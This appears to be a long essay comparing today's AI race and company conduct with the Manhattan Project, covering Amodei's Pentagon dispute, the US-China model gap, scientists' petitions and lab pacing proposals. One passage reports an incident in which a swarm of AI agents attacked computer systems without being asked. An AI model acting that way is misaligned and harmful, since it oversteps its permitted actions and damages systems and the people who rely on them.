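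Amodei told Chang that his position was limited. He said that it was not up to Anthropic to approve or forbid individual military operations, and that most government uses of AI were good. When Chang asked about an American missile that had reportedly hit a girls' school in Iran in February, killing more than 150 people, Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played. He said such a strike would not have broken either of his rules because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had risked its future over these two rules, which would still have allowed Claude to help choose targets in a war.

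Torenberg thought even this was too much for a private company to demand. In a March 2026 essay, he asks the reader to imagine being Truman in mid-1945, with an invasion of Japan ahead and casualty projections in the millions. Oppenheimer, who in this scenario heads the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons, telephones. He has two atomic bombs, but his board is uncomfortable about bombing cities. It will hold a demonstration somewhere uninhabited, or supply a bomb with a switch that disarms it over any population centre. The company will keep bombs of its own and the ability to disable the switch, and Oppenheimer assures Truman that he and his colleagues can be trusted.

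Torenberg admits that it is not obvious what Truman should do, that one might reasonably wish nobody had invented the bomb, and that no law of nature makes the American government the best steward of new inventions. But he argues that somebody will control the weapon, and that if Amodei is right about what AI is, Amodei already has such a weapon and is applying his own values to its use. Torenberg concludes that "America is all we have" until those who object to the government having it explain who deserves it more.

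Anthropic did keep a stronger model than the ones it sold to the public, as the story suggests. The story also shows a problem with Amodei's talk of checks and balances, since nobody elected him to be one of them. But it is slanted in other ways. McBombalds forbids the use Truman wants the bomb for, whereas Anthropic objected to two uses and allowed most of the rest. Truman has one supplier, but the Pentagon had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors. "America" in Torenberg's last line means whoever is in office, though the country also has courts and a legislature that could set the rules. One of Anthropic's two restrictions concerned surveillance, a power that a government can use against its own citizens, and this is the danger that Katzke and Futerman see in a successful national project.

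Torenberg writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and so has a stake in how the government treats them. This is a reason to read him sceptically, but his question about who should hold the power would be just as hard coming from a disinterested person. Anthropic's quarrel with the White House did not last. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's man of the moment* that by late September Amodei had attended a private dinner with Trump at the White House.

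### The comparison misleads

Rhodes is sceptical of the comparison. He told The Information that AI gave him a sense of déjà vu, and that he was first struck by "the moral panic side", the general feeling that a new technology will destroy the world. He recalled that preachers called coal the devil's excrement when people in seventeenth-century Britain began burning it. The car also provoked protests. He said each technology has a dark side and a bright side, and "we slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls" until it becomes a human artefact. He is writing a comic novel in which stupid robots take over the world from everyone except a group of children.

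His view deserves weight because he has written about the history of technology well beyond the bomb. Yet the bomb is the hardest case for it, because the controls arrived after the destruction of two cities and during an arms race, and people have had to keep them working ever since. Coal and cars did a great deal of harm, but societies could learn to manage them slowly because no single mistake could be final. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent implies that societies might not be able to learn this way with AI. The two therefore disagree about whether society would survive its early mistakes with AI, and past panics about survivable technologies can't settle that.

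M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, objects that a bomb has no good use, while AI has many. Barak noticed the same difference when he read Rhodes. A defender of the comparison could answer that fission also gave the world nuclear power, and that AI should be compared with the whole discovery. But the bomb's makers would have lost a weapon by giving it up, while giving up AI could also mean losing the cures for diseases that Amodei expects from it. Because restraint could mean losing more, supporters of a treaty have to show that they can stop the dangerous systems without losing most of the others. Katzke and Futerman try to do this by limiting their case to superintelligence.

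The New Republic went further in 2026 and called the warnings a sales pitch, because a company that compares its product to the atomic bomb is telling investors and generals how powerful it is. Amodei angrily rejects this kind of criticism. He told Chang that the charge of cheap marketing was "itself cheap marketing", and he cites the revenue he says Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos. Some early users told him the model was a "super weapon". That description is both a reason to withhold the model and a very good advertisement for it, so it is impossible to tell from the episode which motive mattered more. The warnings could be accurate either way, and Hinton issued similar ones after leaving a well-paid job at Google.

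The magazine's more damaging points were that the government controlled the Manhattan Project and that the project had a clear endpoint. The physicists had to make a bomb that worked, and in July 1945 they knew they had succeeded. AI companies have no such endpoint, because each model leads to the next. It is therefore hard to say what being first would mean, unless some future system brings the sudden military advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument. Amodei expects others to catch up with models like Mythos. He told Chang that when the "bad guys" have one, the good guys will need an even better model.

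## Where the views part, and what the evidence shows

Amodei's answer to Chang makes sense only if the "bad guys" are close behind. Most people on the Manhattan Project wrongly believed that Germany was.

### Whether the rival is real

They had good reasons for thinking so. German chemists had split the uranium atom first, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, was working for the Nazi government. Many believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. But the museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains that the Germans had concluded before 1943 that trying to build a bomb would probably fail. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme.

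General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg, where the Nazis had given university posts to several leading scientists. The captured men would not talk, but according to HistoryNet, Goudsmit and a colleague went through a trove of papers that included letters to and from Heisenberg. Goudsmit concluded that the Germans had no bomb and were unlikely to build one "in a reasonable time".

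The Germans later gave even better evidence. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists in a country house and secretly recording their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) quotes some of their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word uranium. When the others said no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms, and suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. He would be unlikely to have thought it was a bluff if he had nearly built a bomb himself.

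Goudsmit reached his conclusion eight months before the Trinity test. By then the Germans had been out of the race for two years, and the scientists had lost their main reason for taking part. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had been uneasy for some time but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In *Joseph Rotblat* he recalls learning towards the end of 1944 that they had given up long before. He resigned and returned to England. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

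Everyone else stayed, some for new reasons and some without reconsidering. The war with Japan continued, and the bomb might end it, although nobody thought Japan could build one. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

Belfield advises making sure that a race exists, but checking on a rival is of little use unless people have decided beforehand what they will do if the rival is far behind. Groves sent a mission to check on Germany's bomb project. It found that Germany was far behind, yet only one scientist left the Manhattan Project. By late 1944 the project had its factories, its staff and a second enemy, Japan, to use the bomb on.

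In AI, the rival is close. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters can be downloaded, took to match the best proprietary models on sale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the lower figures may understate the lag.

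These comparisons also leave out any models that either side keeps private. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In May 2026, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* noted that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models private too. The true gap could be wider or narrower than three months, but nothing suggests that China has dropped out as Germany did.

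China has stayed close to the United States with far fewer chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It attributes China's closeness to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic sells the models that it says others are copying, so it has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, part of China's speed comes from the United States, and faster American progress gives China better models to copy. The Soviet bomb project similarly gained speed by spying on the American one.

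None of this shows that being first would be decisive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but the measured gap is about three months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the value of a lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would have to last, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. The bomb is a discouraging precedent for relying on a lead, because the United States had it alone for four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and could not use that time to prevent an arms race.

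Anthropic answers that a lead in AI compounds. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and the best models help to build their successors. If so, followers should fall further behind over time. They haven't yet, at least among public models. Raschka puts the lag at release for three Chinese models at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Amodei dates the sharp acceleration in AI-assisted research only to the summer of 2026, so there has been little time to test the claim.

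Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models in both countries could show whether the real gap is growing. It would also help to know what a few months' lead can gain that a rival cannot later undo. In one modest example, Anthropic says early access to Mythos let Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Those fixes will last after everyone has a similar model. An attacker who used such a lead to get into a rival's power grid and stay there would have a more dangerous advantage.

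### Whether the builders keep a say

By the summer of 1945, some of the bomb's builders were trying to influence how the government used it. Most of them worked at the University of Chicago, where the project's main work was largely finished. In June, a committee of seven chaired by the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before any attack on Japan. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg were members, according to La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*.

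The government did ask four scientists on its advisory panel about a demonstration: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. They replied that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", as quoted on a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books (2008). So some of the builders did have a say, and they supported what officials already meant to do.

In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels, director of the Chicago laboratory, poll the scientists there. Each voter read five options and put the number of his choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

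| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
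| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides can cite these numbers, because about 83 per cent wanted some kind of demonstration but only 13 per cent would have ruled out military use during the war. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, since it could have meant an explosion over an empty bay or over a naval base full of people. The poll covered only one laboratory, and we cannot know how Los Alamos would have voted.

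Szilard's petition of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was more conditional than its reputation suggests. He and the other signers wrote that fear of a German bomb had justified the work and that Germany's defeat had removed that danger. They accepted that the country might "in certain circumstances" still have to use the bomb, but they wanted Truman to publish detailed surrender terms first and give Japan the chance to accept them. They also argued that America's lead carried an "obligation of restraint", since the first country to use such a weapon might open an era of devastation.

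Groves had the petition classified and made sure that Truman did not see it, according to the broadcaster WGBH. The petition might not have changed much even if he had seen it. The Allies published their terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July and Japan's government did not accept them, so Truman could have said that he had met the petition's main condition, although the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb and left the emperor's future unclear. There is no sign that the committee, the poll or the petition altered the decision.

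A company that owns its model has more control over it than the physicists had over the bomb. They were working on an army project, and when the bombs were ready, the army took them away. Anthropic holds the weights of its models and can refuse to supply them, as it did when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restrictions. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so a company can keep some control over its own model without having much influence over what a government does with AI. A company that publishes its weights, as the makers of Kimi do, gives up even control over its own model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

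Decisions also rest with whoever controls the company, and most of the people who build the models are employees, whose position is closer to that of the Chicago scientists than to Amodei's. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing development (Beatrice Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune, 2026). Unlike Szilard, they could publish their appeal, so no general could keep it from the President.

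Whether executives should have this power is a separate question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the AI industry police itself, and thinks Amodei has too much power. Amodei has promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. It would be useful for them to check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments and to report incidents, but he does not say they would have a veto.

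The Pentagon dispute is only one case. A better test would follow several such refusals and record what the government did next. The builders would have real influence if the government usually dropped the plan or accepted limits. If it usually bought the same service from a competitor, they would, roughly like Rotblat, have little more than a clear conscience.

### Whether the comparison changes what people do

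Altman has compared OpenAI with the Manhattan Project since at least 2019, and Amodei identifies with Szilard. Seeing oneself in the bomb's builders may change one's beliefs about how close a rival is, how much being first matters, and whether to speed up or seek agreement. If it does, the effect should show in what Altman and Amodei have done.

Amodei has used the nuclear comparison to argue for holding China back. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he spoke in Davos in January 2026, when the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Chips are closer to the equipment for enriching uranium than to a finished weapon, but the policy he wants is the same either way.

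When ChinaTalk asked how he could support export controls after years of warnings about racing, he said the two were not really opposed. He still worried about a race, particularly between evenly matched countries. The *2028* paper argues that in a close contest, companies release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure. It also expects talks with China to go best when the United States is well ahead. Bohr had warned that an offer made from such a position would look like coercion.

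Since the summer of 2026 Amodei has also wanted to slow the leaders down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, his reasons are that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might do catastrophic damage within a year. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and said that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

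Anthropic has made some sacrifices. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after withholding Mythos in the spring, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The six-week delay is more than symbolic, since it is nearly half of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured, but 14 days is a short time to find out whether a model is safe.

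OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 it reported that it had paused reinforcement-learning training, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, and that its largest planned run was still on hold (The Rundown AI, 2026). On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026).

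Any such agreement needs a measure, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If a model gives the pieces that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

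On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures but doubts that a limit can be based on this one alone. It covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable, and it is easy to game. A company that had reached the limit could also make its models stronger through more reinforcement learning without changing its perplexity. The two companies have shared data that laboratories normally keep secret, which Bohr would probably have liked, but they have not yet agreed on a limit.

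None of this shows that the comparison with the bomb caused anything. Altman was making it in 2019, when he was raising money to go faster, and was still making it in 2025, so the comparison alone cannot explain why he changed course in 2026. Amodei attributes his own change to recent events in AI. Karp used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to argue for building AI weapons, while Schallenberg used it to argue for restricting them.

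Selection is also a problem. People who already think that AI will change history are more likely to pick up a long book about the atomic bomb and to enjoy it. If readers of Rhodes turned out to worry more about China than their colleagues did, they might have been worried before they read the book.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to support such policies. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. A general slowdown would help whoever is ahead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for one. Amodei may be entirely sincere, and his company did give up some revenue over Mythos. But an executive could support most of the same policies for business reasons alone, without Szilard's example.

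The workers' petition doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. It shows that more than 1,200 people wanted a plan for slowing down, but not what share of their colleagues agreed or whether the signers had read about the Manhattan Project.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers would recruit AI staff who had not read Rhodes and randomly assign them one of three readings of equal length. One would follow Szilard up to the letter to Roosevelt, another would cover the Alsos mission and Rotblat's resignation, and the third would be a history of the transistor. Before the reading, and again one week and six months after it, participants would estimate how close China is and how much being first matters, and would choose between speeding up, slowing down and seeking an agreement. They could also play the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, for real money.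 If identification matters, people who read about Szilard should become keener to race than those who read about Rotblat. If the apparent effect is due entirely to selection, the groups should respond similarly.

The study would need about 390 people in each of its three groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations). The total, close to 1,200, is roughly the number who signed the petition. Anthropic's book club could have run a cruder version when it ordered its 100 copies. If 200 employees had wanted one and a lottery had decided who read first, a survey of both halves could have detected an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. A lottery isn't possible among the few people who lead the laboratories, so the best substitute would be a dated record of what each of them believed about the race before opening the book.
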